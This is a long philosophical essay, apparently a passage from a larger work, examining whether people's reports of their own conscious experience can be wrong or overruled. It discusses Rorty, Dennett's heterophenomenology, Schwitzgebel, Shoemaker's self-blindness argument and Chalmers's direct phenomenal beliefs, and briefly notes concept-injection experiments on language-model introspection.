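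*Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility* (Tortoreto, 2024) shows how easily writers on the subject shift between these properties. In 1973, Frank Jackson used "incorrigibility" for the thesis that believing you are in pain logically entails being in pain, which is infallibility. He used "privileged access" for the thesis that such beliefs may be false but nobody else can show it, which is nearer to incorrigibility. A. J. Ayer moved from infallibility towards incorrigibility in seven years. In 1956 he wrote that he could not think he felt a headache when he did not, but by 1963 he said only that a person describing his present feelings "may not be infallible, but still his word is sovereign".

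Norman Malcolm argued that, given how we use the word "pain", the sentence "I doubt whether I'm in pain" makes no sense. As Tortoreto points out, this rule of usage doesn't make the speaker any better at finding things out. Similarly, a rule against doubting one's own horoscope wouldn't make horoscopes more accurate.

### The man who was wrong about red

In *An Epistemological Nightmare*, the logician Smullyan (1982) imagines a man named Frank who has been cured of an eye disease that made him see colours wrongly. Frank visits an "experimental epistemologist", who holds up a book and asks what colour it is. Frank wants to say nothing that anyone could refute, so he answers that it seems red to him. The epistemologist tells him he is wrong. A machine called the cerebroscope is scanning every nerve cell in Frank's brain, and according to its dials the book does not seem red to him.

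Frank then says only that it seems to him that the book seems red, and he is wrong again. He tries "I believe that this book is red" and then "I believe that I believe that this book is red". The epistemologist checks the dials and says both are false. Frank concludes that he must have infinitely many erroneous beliefs, but the epistemologist corrects him. If the first statement is false, Frank doesn't believe the book is red. If the second is also false, he doesn't believe that he believes it, so he has no mistaken belief about his own belief. The same reasoning applies to each further statement, so only his statements were wrong. The book is in fact red, and Frank would have avoided these corrections if he had just said so.

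In Raff's terms, the story challenges Type 1 but not Type 2, because Frank never believes anything false about his own mind. He isn't lying, and most people would call his report sincere, but he doesn't believe what he says. So "sincere" in clause 2 is ambiguous. If it means that the speaker isn't trying to deceive anyone, Frank's reports are sincere and false. If it means that the speaker believes what he says, they aren't sincere, and we need a way to tell which reports are sincere that goes beyond asking the speaker.

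Six months later a doctor explains to Frank why the machine was right. Frank's eyes perceived the correct colour, but the lingering memory of his illness kept him from believing it. If he had really believed the book was red, he would have said "it's red", and the timidity of "it seems red to me" showed his doubt. This explanation depends on reading "seems" epistemically, as a hedged belief. A commenter on a LessWrong repost of *An Epistemological Nightmare* thought Smullyan had missed the mark for this reason. On this view, the machine might have refuted "I think the book is red", because Frank only half believed it, but he had said that it *seemed* red. If we take that as a report of a phenomenal presentation, the doctor's own account suggests that Frank was right, since he was by then seeing the book correctly.

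The doctor also gives an example that doesn't involve a machine. A Christian Scientist with a raging toothache groaned and moaned but denied feeling pain, saying that pain is an illusion and nobody feels it. The doctor thinks the man was simply mistaken. But he may have been reciting a doctrine, or using "pain" for something his religion taught him did not exist, in which case he misdescribed his feeling without misjudging it. It is hard to find an example that completely rules out this kind of explanation.

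When Frank asks the epistemologist why anyone should trust the machine, the epistemologist says only that the evidence would take several years to study. The obvious way to build a cerebroscope would be to scan many people while they say that things look red to them, and find what the scans have in common. The machine's authority would then come from reports, but we could still have reason to trust it over a particular report. People first judged heat by touch, and once thermometers agreed well enough with touch, they used thermometers to correct it. If the cerebroscope agreed with ten thousand confident speakers and disagreed with one man who had recently had an eye disease, it would be reasonable to side with the machine. If it disagreed with half of all speakers, we would conclude that it was faulty. So reports can collectively have authority over the machine even if no single report does.

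At the other extreme, the epistemologist takes nobody's word, including his own. When Frank asks him whether he is frightened, the epistemologist checks the machine's dials and finds that he is. The dials then indicate that the best thing he can do is stop trusting the machine. He cannot decide whether to follow this advice, because he would have to consult the machine to find out which argument convinces him.

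### Nobody has a way to overrule her

Richard Rorty, an American philosopher, proposed in 1970 that incorrigibility is what marks the mental off from the physical. His definition, as Schwitzgebel (2006), in *No unchallengeable epistemic authority, of any sort, regarding our own conscious experience*, quotes it, has two conditions. A subject S believes incorrigibly that p at time t if and only if:

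1. S believes that p at t; and
2. there are "no accepted procedures by applying which it would be rational" for anyone to conclude that not-p, given that S believes p at t.

These conditions don't require p to be true, and they leave open whether S has an inner faculty that makes her reliable. The second condition is about what the rest of us do. When a woman says she has a ringing in her ears, we have no test that would make it rational to deny it, so we take her word. The word "accepted" makes this relative to a time and a community. *Rorty's Mark of the Mental and His Disappearance Theory* (1974), a discussion by Sikora, uses "incorrigible" to mean "treated as incorrigible", which is a fair gloss.

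Rorty applied the definition strictly only to thoughts and sensations, which he called mental events. He called beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions mental features. Reports of these are only nearly incorrigible, because the person's later behavior can override them. For example, a man may say he isn't afraid of dogs and then cross the road to avoid one. Reports of more momentary states are harder to override. Rorty saw little difference between saying that you are afraid of the green slime you have just met and saying that you had a sense of fright when you met it.

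He was also wary of "looks". "This looks brown to me now" may report a sensation, but it may merely express hesitation about calling the thing brown, in which case it reports nothing. If he is right, a researcher who wants to treat her subjects' answers as incorrigible has to make sure they are not just hedging, as Frank was.

Rorty requires only that nobody can correct the report, so he avoids an objection that David Armstrong raised against stronger views. Armstrong thought it made no sense to speak of knowledge where error is logically impossible, and wrote, "If you can't be wrong, you can't be right either." On Rorty's account you can be wrong. Armstrong also observed that it takes time to say "I am in pain now". At the beginning of the sentence the speaker relies on a prediction about its end, and by the end she relies on memory of its beginning. Tortoreto, following Jackson, replies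 that incorrigibility belongs to propositions, which have no duration. That may defend a thesis about beliefs, but clause 2 is about reports, which take time to make, whether by speaking or by pressing a button. Rorty's second condition handles this objection better, because even if the speaker's report is a second out of date, we have no accepted way of showing that it is.

Rorty concluded that if neuroscientists found a procedure for checking reports of sensations, and everyone came to accept it, those reports would lose their special status and the mark of the mental would disappear. One critic replied that such contingent matters do not affect the boundary between the mental and the physical. Whether we can correct a report depends on the tools we have, and it would be odd if building better tools moved that boundary. The same critic denied that these reports are incorrigible even now,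 since people cling to false beliefs about their simplest sensations and we can often explain how and why. The critic also said that some mental events have no description that anybody would treat as beyond correction. The faint unease of having forgotten something, for example, is hard to put into exact words. It is also hard to define the mental by incorrigibility without presupposing the mental, as Rorty's first condition does when it mentions belief.

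Tortoreto wants to keep the definition but reject the conclusion. He imagines scientists who establish that a woman is thinking of her mother, although she says she is thinking of nothing. They would still want to know why she is thinking of her mother and why she lied about it, and both questions use mental vocabulary. He also imagines a patient who consistently reports intense pain while brain scans show none of the usual activity. He thinks we should not conclude that the patient feels nothing.

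His revised definition assumes that each subject is "deeply related" to propositions that ascribe a conscious state to himself, then repeats Rorty's condition that no accepted empirical procedure would make it rational to disbelieve him. The added assumption doesn't seem to add much, since it doesn't explain what the relation is or how it protects the belief. The more interesting suggestion is that incorrigibility comes in degrees. Someone with a sharp pain has final authority on it, while someone who feels vaguely melancholy has final authority on having some such feeling, but not on exactly what it is or what caused it. An experimenter could therefore give more weight to "I saw something" than to "I saw a slightly greenish diamond".

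Tortoreto extends the idea to blindsight, which he calls quasi-incorrigible because the patient is unaware of the processes that guide his guesses. This goes too far, because incorrigibility applies to a subject's belief about his own state, and the blindsight patient has no belief about that state.

Tortoreto's other test case is a real one, the Hogan twins, who are joined at the head with a bridge of tissue connecting their brains. Each reports being directly aware of some of the other's sensations. This is awkward for Katalin Farkas, who holds that a state is mental if its subject has a kind of access to it that nobody else has. Tortoreto thinks the twins' reports are still incorrigible, because no empirical procedure could correct either twin. But suppose one twin called a shared sensation a tickle and the other called it a pain. If they were right that they shared it, we would have a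 reason to doubt one of them, which we don't have with an ordinary sensation.

### When a robot would have the last word

Dennett liked Rorty's idea because it makes authority something a mechanism could acquire. In *The Case for Rorts*, Dennett (2000) shortens "incorrigible reports" to "rorts" in Rorty's honour and describes a robot that its builders have repeatedly patched over many generations. Nothing in the robot is private, so an engineer could in theory trace any of its statements about itself back through the machinery and find out whether it was accurate. But the machinery is now so tangled with improvised fixes that the robot's own account is the best one available. The builders would therefore do well to treat it as incorrigible.

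*Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (Dennett, 1994) discusses a real robot, Cog, which a group at MIT led by Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein was building. Cog had a torso, two arms and two moving video eyes, and it was to go through a long artificial infancy. The meaning of a signal from its touch-sensitive skin would depend on how the central system used it, and that use could change with Cog's experience. Engineers could copy designs that Cog had learned straight into its successor, Cog-II, without working them out by hand. Dennett expected that if such a robot ever came to converse fluently, it would rival the people monitoring it as a source of knowledge about what it was doing and why.

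The builders would defer to reports because checking them was too much trouble, and would stop deferring if checking became easy. Researchers have begun checking language models' reports by planting a state in a model and then asking about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic measured the pattern of internal activity that went with a concept, such as text written in capitals, and added that pattern to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might have planted a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1, which was among the best performers and which Anthropic has since superseded, detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable setting, and rarely if ever reported one when he had planted nothing. In another experiment he put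 an out-of-place word into the model's own reply. The model normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if he had added the matching concept to its earlier activity. The experimenter knows what he planted and can check the reports against it, so they are not incorrigible in Rorty's sense. The reports concern a pattern of activity, and the results leave open whether there is anything it is like to have it.

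The same is true of Dennett's robot. Its builders might defer to it about everything and still disagree about whether it felt anything. A phenomenal realist would say that their deference leaves this question open. Dennett would deny that, and Rorty's definition supports neither view.

### Heterophenomenology

Dennett calls his way of using reports heterophenomenology, meaning the phenomenology of another person rather than oneself. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) presents it as just what careful experimenters already do. It applies to a volunteer looking at the two lines as follows.

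The raw data are the experimenter's recordings of the session, which include the sounds the volunteer makes, the timing of her button presses, and what happens in her brain and in the room. Somebody then transcribes the sounds into words, leaving out coughs. This takes some judgement, but typists who worked separately and knew nothing about the experiment would mostly agree. Next the experimenter interprets the words as speech acts. For example, he takes "The bottom one's longer" as an assertion. A button press can also be a speech act if the instructions give it a meaning such as "now I see it". From the speech acts he works out what the volunteer believes about her experience, and he collects these beliefs into a catalogue, which Dennett calls her heterophenomenological world. This is the world according to her, and the experimenter takes no position on whether it matches the real one.

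That last step would be odd in ordinary conversation. Dennett imagines someone bursting into his laboratory to warn him that the building is on fire. He writes down that she believes the building is on fire and asks what it is like for her to think so. He respects her completely in one sense, since he records everything she says, but he doesn't show her the ordinary respect of taking her warning seriously.

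Dennett thinks good research requires this reserve. In experiments by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, volunteers had to decide whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles, and most said they did it by rotating one of the objects in their mind's eye. Shepard timed their answers instead of taking their word for it, and found that practised volunteers took roughly one more second for every 60 degrees of difference between the drawings. Other psychologists explained this result without rotating images, and the volunteers' reports did not settle the argument, which went on for decades.

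Joseph Levine objected that a theory of consciousness must account for experiences themselves, not only people's judgments about them. Dennett replies with a dilemma. If you have experiences that you don't believe you have, they are as inaccessible to you as to everyone else, so adding them to the data gains nothing. If you believe you have experiences that you don't have, a theory needs to explain your belief. The first half of this reply is weaker than he suggests, because people can have indirect evidence of things they can't observe.

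Dennett accepts this when he discusses masked priming. An experimenter flashes the word "scared" and almost immediately covers it with another image. People say they saw no word, but when asked to complete the stem "fri-", they are more likely than others to write "fright". They may have been conscious of the word and forgotten it immediately, or they may have picked it up unconsciously. The catalogue includes no word, because it seems to them that there was none. Dennett holds that a good theory, confirmed in other cases, might still give scientists reason to prefer one explanation, and people would then learn from the theory whether they had been conscious of the word. In 1992 he and Kinsbourne had argued that there was no difference between two similar explanations of colour phi. He leaves that option open here too, adding that scientists might find good reasons to declare the question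 ill-posed.

Chalmers prefers a more trusting method, which Max Velmans calls critical phenomenology. Scientists using it accept a report as a guide to the subject's experience unless they have a specific reason to doubt it. Dennett challenged both men to describe an experiment that their method would permit and his would not. Chalmers conceded that there is none, but said the two sides interpret the results differently. He treats a report as fallible evidence of what the subject experienced, whereas Dennett treats it as settling what she believes and waits for a theory before concluding more.

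### Dictatorial authority

Heterophenomenology would give clause 2 little support if it were only a rule for collecting data, but Dennett sometimes made it sound like much more. In *Consciousness Explained*, he promised subjects "total, dictatorial authority over the account of how it seems to you", and then glossed this as "what it is like to be you". This puzzled Schwitzgebel, because Dennett also insists that people are often badly wrong about their own experience. In 2002, Dennett wrote, "You can't have infallibility about your own consciousness. Period."

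Schwitzgebel identifies three kinds of authority that Dennett grants to people describing their experience. One is the authority of a novelist. Arthur Conan Doyle could not be wrong about the colour of Sherlock Holmes's easy chair, and Dennett says that experimenters should treat a subject's account in the same way, at least to begin with. Schwitzgebel answers that Doyle is safe from error only because the chair is fictional, whereas people who describe their experience are trying to describe something real. They are more like witnesses in court, who may choose their own words but can still be wrong about what happened. And if they were writing fiction, Dennett could not also say that they make mistakes.

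Dennett also writes in places as if subjects are right about "what it is like" even when they are wrong about what is going on in them. Philosophers normally use "what it is like" to mean conscious experience itself, so this would require two sets of facts where philosophers had generally supposed there was one. Schwitzgebel tries to make sense of the idea with an example. His five-year-old son concluded that the refrigerator light was always on because it was on every time he opened the door. The boy was wrong, but it is *like* the light's always being on, in that there is light whenever anybody needs it. Perhaps people are similarly wrong that their whole visual field is full of detail, but right that it is like that, because they can get the detail by moving their eyes. Schwitzgebel rejects this suggestion because it relies on two meanings of "like", and because people have no special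 authority about what resembles what.

The remaining form of authority is incorrigibility in Rorty's sense, which Dennett limited by saying that a speaker may be wrong even though there may be no way to correct her. Schwitzgebel imagines that you are the only person who has ever visited the Isle of Noo-Na, which makes you the best authority on its plants. You describe the inside of a flower in detail, but experts know similar flowers from nearby islands, and all of these flowers differ from your description in one feature. The experts have good theoretical reasons to think that this feature hardly varies, and they can explain how an amateur would misperceive it. They could reasonably correct you despite your protests, although none of them has been to the island. Schwitzgebel thinks outsiders can build the same kind of case against a report of experience, and that Dennett did so himself when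 he argued that vision away from the centre of gaze is much poorer than people claim.

This seems to me the weakest point for a defender of Rorty, though not a fatal one for every report.

The argument works best against detailed claims. If you had reported only that there were flowers on Noo-Na, it is hard to see what the experts could have objected to.

Dennett replied in 2007 that subjects have dictatorial authority only over the unwitting metaphors in which they compose their accounts. He compared them to cavemen transported to the twenty-first century who have to describe a pencil as a slender woody plant with a black centre that leaves marks on square white leaves. Schwitzgebel thought the comparison helped show how poor our words for experience are, but did not resolve the inconsistency. Cavemen can't make their descriptions true by uttering them. Schwitzgebel (2024) also recalls thinking,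 in *Flexible Pluralism about Others' Interpretation of Your Philosophical Work*, that he could choose to call the sun an all-penetrating eye without knowing anything about the sun.

The two men discussed this at a conference that June. Schwitzgebel then emailed Dennett an interpretation, which Dennett endorsed. Schwitzgebel (2007) sets it out in *Making Sense of Dennett's Views on Introspection*. On this interpretation, reports of experience involve two sorts of seeming, which Dennett had not clearly distinguished. We have "almost unchallengeable authority" over the first, our judgements about our experience, but no special authority over the second, the stream of experience behind those judgements.

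His example is the common conviction that one's visual field is clear and detailed almost to the edges. When people look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from one side at arm's length, most are amazed at how near the centre it has to come before they can tell its suit and value. Someone who sincerely says that everything is clear at once is right about how she takes her experience to be but, in Schwitzgebel's view, wrong about the experience itself. One commenter on the post replied that the test shows only how little information people have about the edge of the visual field, and that Dennett should say so without bringing in a second kind of seeming.

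The settlement was never very firm. Schwitzgebel warned at the time that Dennett might change his mind, and in 2012 said he had become less convinced that Dennett should endorse it. After Dennett's death in 2024, he wrote that other junior scholars had come away from conversations with different interpretations, each feeling that Dennett had approved theirs. Any claim about what Dennett thought has to allow for that, but the distinction can be sound whether or not he endorsed it.

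The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Some Questions on Heterophenomenology*, asked what people's authority over their judgements amounts to. If a judgement is just the report, the authority is trivial, since people issue their own reports. If it is a belief behind the report, there is no obvious reason why people couldn't make mistakes in putting it into words, as the learner with the itching arm does. He also noticed that the same protection is available on any subject. Someone who worries that "the Democrats will lose" might be false can retreat to "it seems to me that the Democrats will lose" and be nearly safe, so the safety is not specific to consciousness. Schwitzgebel agreed, and said it was somewhat misleading of Dennett to speak as though it were. This is a more charitable reading than that Dennett flatly contradicted himself.

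The blog post *A Note on Heterophenomenology* raises a related worry, that Dennett never requires his subjects not to be lying or speaking ironically. Dennett did address lying, but only by giving subjects the benefit of the doubt. That may be enough for a catalogue whose truth is left open. But Clause 2 treats a sincere report as final, so it needs a test of sincerity, which it lacks.

### What clause 2 can claim

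The woman in the playing card experiment says, before she is handed a card, that her visual field is sharp almost to the edges. If reports of seemings are infallible, clause 2 holds as written, and nothing that happens with the card can count against her. A defender of infallibility would have to say that the card shows how much she can identify at the edge of her vision, not how the edge looks to her. That reply is coherent, but the defender would have to give it for every experiment that seemed to contradict a report.

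On Rorty's account, clause 2 is a rule about what other people may reasonably assert, and it holds only until the community accepts a procedure for overruling her, perhaps the test with the card. An operational definition can include such a temporary rule, since scientists often replace their procedures, but nobody could use the rule to show that her report was true. Tortoreto's degrees would let the clause hold more firmly for "I can see something over there" than for "it is sharp".

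For the heterophenomenologist, the subject's report settles what goes into the catalogue. Clause 2 is then safe but weak, because a zombie could have a catalogue identical to hers. Adding Dennett's view that there is no real seeming over and above judging makes the clause stronger, but then that view, not the method of collecting reports, makes her judgement the whole of how things seem.

The 2007 settlement leaves clause 2 nearly intact for propositional seemings. If clause 1 means that the subject judges things to be some way, her sincere report almost settles what she judges, apart from slips of the tongue and wrong words. If clause 1 means that she has a phenomenal presentation, her report is evidence about it, and we have to drop the word "settles". Critical phenomenology leads to the same conclusion, but starts with more trust in the subject.

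So a person's word is nearly final on one reading of "seems", but that reading applies equally well to an opinion about an election. On the reading that makes the definition one of phenomenal consciousness, her reports can be wrong. A researcher can still stipulate that, for a particular study, whatever a volunteer reports counts as what she experienced. This is often a sensible way to run a study, but it gives her reports authority only by stipulation, like an umpire's calls in a game. To give them more authority than that, one would have to find reports of phenomenal presentations that could not be false. Several philosophers think the simplest ones qualify.

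## The case that some reports cannot be wrong

The most famous claim of this kind is in René Descartes's *Second Meditation* (1641). Descartes treats as false anything he can find a reason to doubt, and imagines that a powerful and cunning spirit is deceiving him about everything. He can still be sure that he exists, since the spirit could not deceive him if he did not. He then asks what else he can be sure of. He sees a light, hears a noise and feels heat, but he may be asleep, with none of these around him. Even so, he says, he certainly seems "to be seeing, hearing, getting hot", and this cannot be false.

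It is hard to describe a deception that would make Descartes wrong about what he seems to sense. Chalmers observes that even philosophers who invent sceptical stories almost always leave the victim's experience unchanged. But Descartes adds that seeming to sense, taken strictly, is just thinking, which leaves open whether he means a propositional seeming or a phenomenal presentation. If he means a presentation, he needs to explain why his belief about the felt appearance must match it.

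Descartes does not seem to have thought that our judgments about our sensations are automatically correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) quotes him writing in 1644 that we can perceive our sensations clearly if we judge only what we are inwardly aware of, and that this rule is very hard to follow. Modern defenders keep the claim narrow too. In an example from the same article, Kate believes her therapist, who mistakenly tells her that she resents her mother. Her belief about her own mind is false, but she got it from somebody else, and resentment is not a sensation. The claim worth defending concerns beliefs that a person forms by attending to a current sensation.

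### Heat and pain

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, appears to give a reason for the match. He was answering philosophers who identified pain with the stimulation of certain nerve fibres, called C-fibres, much as physicists identify heat with the motion of molecules. People pick out heat by the sensation it causes in them, but either can occur without the other. A fire would heat the air even if nobody were there to feel it, and someone could have the sensation with no heat nearby, and so have the same evidence as a person standing by the fire. With pain, anyone who has exactly the evidence of a person in pain is in pain. In Kripke's words, there is "no 'appearance' beyond the mental phenomenon itself".

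Galen Strawson's version is that "to seem to feel pain is to be in pain". Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, quotes it as an instance of what he calls the no-gap thesis, that appearance and reality cannot differ where experience is concerned. The thesis is convincing if "seem" refers to the felt appearance. Kripke's argument needs only the premise that whatever feels like pain is pain, not that anyone who believes she is in pain is right. Suppose a boy who dreads injections cries out when the nurse dabs his arm with cotton wool. If it felt like pain to him, he was in pain, even though it was only cotton wool. But perhaps he felt something cold and, because he was frightened, judged that it hurt. Kripke's comparison of pain with heat does not rule this out.

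Shabasson describes a thought experiment that makes such a mistake look very odd. A machine interferes with a woman's brain for ten minutes so that her awareness of her experience is completely wrong. On the first setting, she is in excruciating pain but is aware of it as intense pleasure, and she remembers it as pleasure afterwards. On the second, she has intense pleasure but is aware of it as excruciating pain. He bets that anyone who had to choose would take the first setting. If so, nobody cares about a pain that the person having it is aware of only as pleasure, and it is hard to see what makes it a pain at all. Shabasson himself distrusts the intuition that we know our experiences infallibly, and he uses the machine as one step in his argument for illusionism. A realist could still take it as a reason to say that being in pain and being aware of being in pain always go together.

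The bet is less safe than it looks. If the ten minutes feel pleasant to her, she is having pleasure, and the machine has not made her mistaken. If she only judges them pleasant and remembers them that way, a sensible person might well refuse. Few people would agree to surgery without an anaesthetic, even if a drug would make them sincerely believe they were enjoying it.

### A man blind to his own pain

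The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker attacked the theory, which goes back to John Locke, that introspection is a kind of inner perception. If it were, a person could presumably lose it, as others lose their sight, and still have ordinary sensations. Shoemaker argued that no one could feel pain without ever being introspectively aware of it. Schwitzgebel wrote in a 2008 blog post, *Self-Blindness?*, that he knew of no clear clinical case of this.

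*Shoemaker on self-blindness* (Byrne and Paul, 2015) quotes Shoemaker's definition of self-blindness. A man who is self-blind to pain has the concept of pain and is as rational and intelligent as anyone else. He lacks only introspective access to his pain, though he can find out that he is in pain as other people would, by watching his behaviour or studying his nervous system. A soldier who does not notice his wound until after the battle is not self-blind, because he has only failed to introspect on one occasion.

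*A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) reconstructs the argument as depending on whether the self-blind man minds his pain. If he does, he should do what people in pain do, such as fetch aspirin, but he could not say why, and Shoemaker doubts that we could still describe him as acting on his dislike of a pain. Another possibility is that the pain is unpleasant but he does not mind it. *Rationalism* (2015), a handout from an MIT seminar on self-knowledge, quotes Shoemaker's verdict on this case, "his pains hurt, but they don't hurt him", which he calls nonsense. If it made sense, any of us might be suffering terribly during what we take to be innocent pastimes. The last possibility is that the state is not unpleasant and he does not mind it, and the guide answers for Shoemaker that it would then not be a pain.

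A pain that hurts nobody is hard to make sense of. The MIT handout notes that doctors speak of "chronic insensitivity to pain" and not "chronic painlessness", but this is weak evidence for unfelt pain, since doctors may only mean that these patients do not feel their injuries. The better reply is that the man might mind his pain without knowing it. Kimble, in *Inner Sense and the Broad Perceptual Model*, argues that a creature could strongly dislike its pain and want it to stop while unaware of both the pain and the dislike. He also mentions babies and monkeys, which feel pain although they cannot think of themselves as being in pain.

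Shoemaker leaves out babies and monkeys, because a self-blind person must have the concept of pain. The guide compares this to trying to prove that humans cannot live past 120 by considering only short-lived humans. Necessarily, none of them lives past 120, but that is because of how we chose them, not because they are human. Similarly, the ability to know one's pains may come with having the concept of pain rather than with pain itself.

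Shoemaker also made an argument about how things look, which is closer to clause 1. He imagines a woman who judges the colours of things correctly but cannot introspect how they look to her. If she knows that a red lamp is shining on a white wall, she will say that the wall is white, and she can work out that it must look red. If she doesn't know about the lamp, she will be unsure what colour the wall is. Anyone would be, but most people could still say that it looks red, and she could not. Shoemaker concludes that she does not have visual experiences in the sense that we do. The guide replies, reasonably, that the case shows only how we could detect her blindness.

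Byrne and Paul regard a different argument, about beliefs, as Shoemaker's main one. In it, George is self-blind to his beliefs but clever enough to see that "it's raining but I don't believe it" is absurd. When someone asks whether he believes that it is raining, he considers whether it is raining and answers accordingly. Nothing he says or does will ever give him away, so Shoemaker thinks it absurd to call him self-blind. Byrne and Paul ask why George has not just found a way to fake self-knowledge. They compare him with people with red-green colour blindness, who use other cues so well that nobody discovered the condition until 1798. In *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003), Amy Kind makes the related complaint that Shoemaker conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge. In any case, George's method would not work well for sensations, because he cannot settle whether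 he has a headache by looking at the sky or anything else.

Even if the argument about pain succeeded, it would show only that pain is self-intimating, or nearly so, in rational people, and not that their beliefs about pain are infallible, as clause 2 requires. To show that, Shoemaker needs his further account of introspective belief. As Stoljar explains it in *Rationality and Acquaintance in Theories of Introspection*, to believe introspectively that you are in a state just is to be in that state while being rational and meeting certain background conditions, such as caring whether you are in it. If the pain is part of the belief, nobody can have the belief without the pain.

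This account denies that mental states and beliefs about them are "wholly distinct existences", the idea that Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, identifies as Shoemaker's target. Stoljar objects that irrational people can also believe that they are in pain, so rationality can hardly be part of what the belief consists in. This is a good objection to including rationality, but it does not count against including the pain.

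### Direct acquaintance

Another tradition, usually associated with Bertrand Russell, holds that we know our experiences by acquaintance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with knowing that it rained last night because the pavement is wet. That knowledge depends on being aware of the pavement, and a chain of events connects it to the rain. Someone acquainted with her pain doesn't need to be aware of anything else first, and no process comes between the pain and her awareness of it.

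An inner-perception theory of the sort Shoemaker attacked can distinguish a pain from the state that registers it and from the resulting belief. The registering state can fail, as an eye can. On the acquaintance view, as Stoljar presents it, it is necessarily true that a person is in a conscious state if and only if she is acquainted with being in it. This leaves no separate representation that could misrepresent the pain, which removes one source of error.

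But a subject can be acquainted with a quality such as pain without having a concept of it or a belief about it, as Chalmers, who accepts acquaintance, points out. To form a belief, she has to attend to the quality and think of it in some way. Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that this may take little more than redirecting her attention, because having the experience already involves awareness of it. That is plausible for a belief such as "I feel like *this*". But to believe "I have a stabbing pain in my left knee", she also has to classify what she feels, and she might get that wrong.

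Stoljar uses an example from Descartes to show that beliefs about an experience can miss details of it. Someone looking at a figure with a thousand sides cannot tell by introspection whether she is seeing a thousand sides or a thousand and one. Stoljar also objects to acquaintance itself. Animals that can suffer but not reason would be acquainted with their pains, so they would have a good reason to believe that they were in pain and no reason against it. It would follow that they ought to believe it, which is absurd if they cannot have such beliefs. A defender of acquaintance can reply that a reason to believe something does not oblige a creature to believe it if the creature can't. But Stoljar thinks it will be hard to say what else the creature would need without adopting his own theory, on which introspection is simply a capacity that rational agents have.

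### Four concepts of one experience

Chalmers offers the most careful attempt to say which beliefs about experience cannot be wrong. He assumes phenomenal realism and remarks that those who reject it may want to stop reading. He distinguishes four concepts a person can have of the quality of her own experience when she looks at something red and attends to how its colour looks. They are easiest to tell apart in the case of a woman whose experiences of red and green are, without her knowing it, the reverse of her neighbours'.

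| Concept | What it means, roughly | What it picks out when she looks at a tomato |
|---|---|---|
| Community | The quality that red things typically cause in normal people around here | The quality that her neighbours have when they look at tomatoes, which she is not having |
| Individual | The quality that red things typically cause in me | The quality she is having, which her neighbours have when they look at grass |
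| Demonstrative (E) | This quality, whatever it happens to be | The quality she is having |
| Pure (R) | A particular quality, thought of as the quality it is | The quality she is having |

If "I am having a red experience" uses the community's concept of red experience, someone whose red and green experiences are swapped relative to other people's says something false whenever she says it while looking at a tomato, and she has no way of noticing. Chalmers cites Martine Nida-Rümelin, who argues from the genetics and neurobiology of colour blindness that a small fraction of people may have colour experiences swapped in this way.

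The demonstrative and pure concepts are harder to tell apart, because both pick out the quality a person is attending to. Chalmers illustrates the difference with an example in which Jill promises to show Jack her favourite shape and then shows him a circle. Jack can think "her favourite shape is this one", which would be true whatever shape she had shown him. He can also think "this shape is a circle", which is a more substantial thought. Mary, the scientist who sees red for the first time, can likewise think of the quality as "this one, whatever it is", which is the demonstrative concept E, or as the very quality that it is, which is the pure concept R. The belief that E = R is a discovery for her, since she could not have worked out by reasoning beforehand that she would now be attending to that quality and not some other.

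### Why a direct belief cannot be false

On this account, Mary forms her concept R by attending to the quality of her experience and taking that quality up into the concept as its content. If the quality had been different and everything else about her the same, the concept would have been different too. In support, Chalmers asks us to imagine two women who are physically identical and have exactly the same experiences. On first seeing a tomato, one comes to believe that tomatoes cause this red quality in people, and the other that they cause a green one. He doubts that we can really conceive of this. He does not present this as a proof, and calls the dependence of the concept on the quality a plausible working hypothesis.

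Chalmers calls a concept a *direct phenomenal concept* if it gets its content from the experience being attended to. A *direct phenomenal belief* has the form E = R, where a single act of attention both picks out the experience (E) and supplies the concept applied to it (R). Such a belief is like a label on a paint tin made with a dab of the paint inside. The dab cannot show the wrong colour, because if the paint had been green, the dab would have been green too. But a dab lasts for years and may fade, while a direct concept lasts only about as long as the experience that gives it its content.

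Chalmers's "Incorrigibility Thesis" is that a direct phenomenal belief cannot be false ("incorrigible" here means infallible). David Armstrong and others argued against infallibility in general that a belief and an experience are distinct, so either could occur without the other. This objection does not apply to direct phenomenal beliefs, because the experience is part of what makes such a belief the belief it is.

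He thinks only experience allows this. If an object two metres tall looks one metre tall, a viewer who forms a concept of its height by looking at it will form a concept of one metre. The object's real height affects her concept only through how tall it looks.

### Two patches wrongly matched

The thesis is easiest to misunderstand when someone makes a mistake about her own experience. Suppose the colours of two patches look slightly different to a woman, but she wrongly judges that they look the same. Call the quality of the left patch E1 when she thinks of it as "this quality", and the quality of the right patch E2. She also forms a direct concept from each patch, R1 from the left and R2 from the right. According to the thesis, her mistake does not show that R1 and R2 have the same content, so it does not show that either concept gets its patch wrong.

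Chalmers answers that each concept takes its content from its own patch, however she thinks the patches compare. So E1 = R1 and E2 = R2 are true, while R1 = R2, E1 = E2, E1 = R2 and E2 = R1 are false. She identifies each colour correctly but wrongly takes them to be the same.

Chalmers deals in the same way with a man who expects a burn, touches something cold and for a moment takes the sensation to be hot. If the man forms a direct concept of the sensation, it is a concept of coldness, and his belief that the sensation is like *that* is true. His mistake is to class it as "hot", a concept he had before he touched anything. A sensation that changes very quickly does not create an error either. Chalmers pictures the concept as having a slot that the current quality fills, so the content changes when the quality does.

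This matters for the two-lines illusion, because "the lower line looks longer" is a comparison. The viewer might be infallible in believing of each line that it looks like *this*, and still be wrong that one looks longer than the other. She could perhaps attend to the difference between the looks as a single quality and form a direct concept of it. But once she describes the difference as one of length and says which line looks longer, she is using concepts she already had.

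### What the thesis leaves out

Chalmers says plainly that most beliefs about experience are not direct. His thesis does not cover the following cases.

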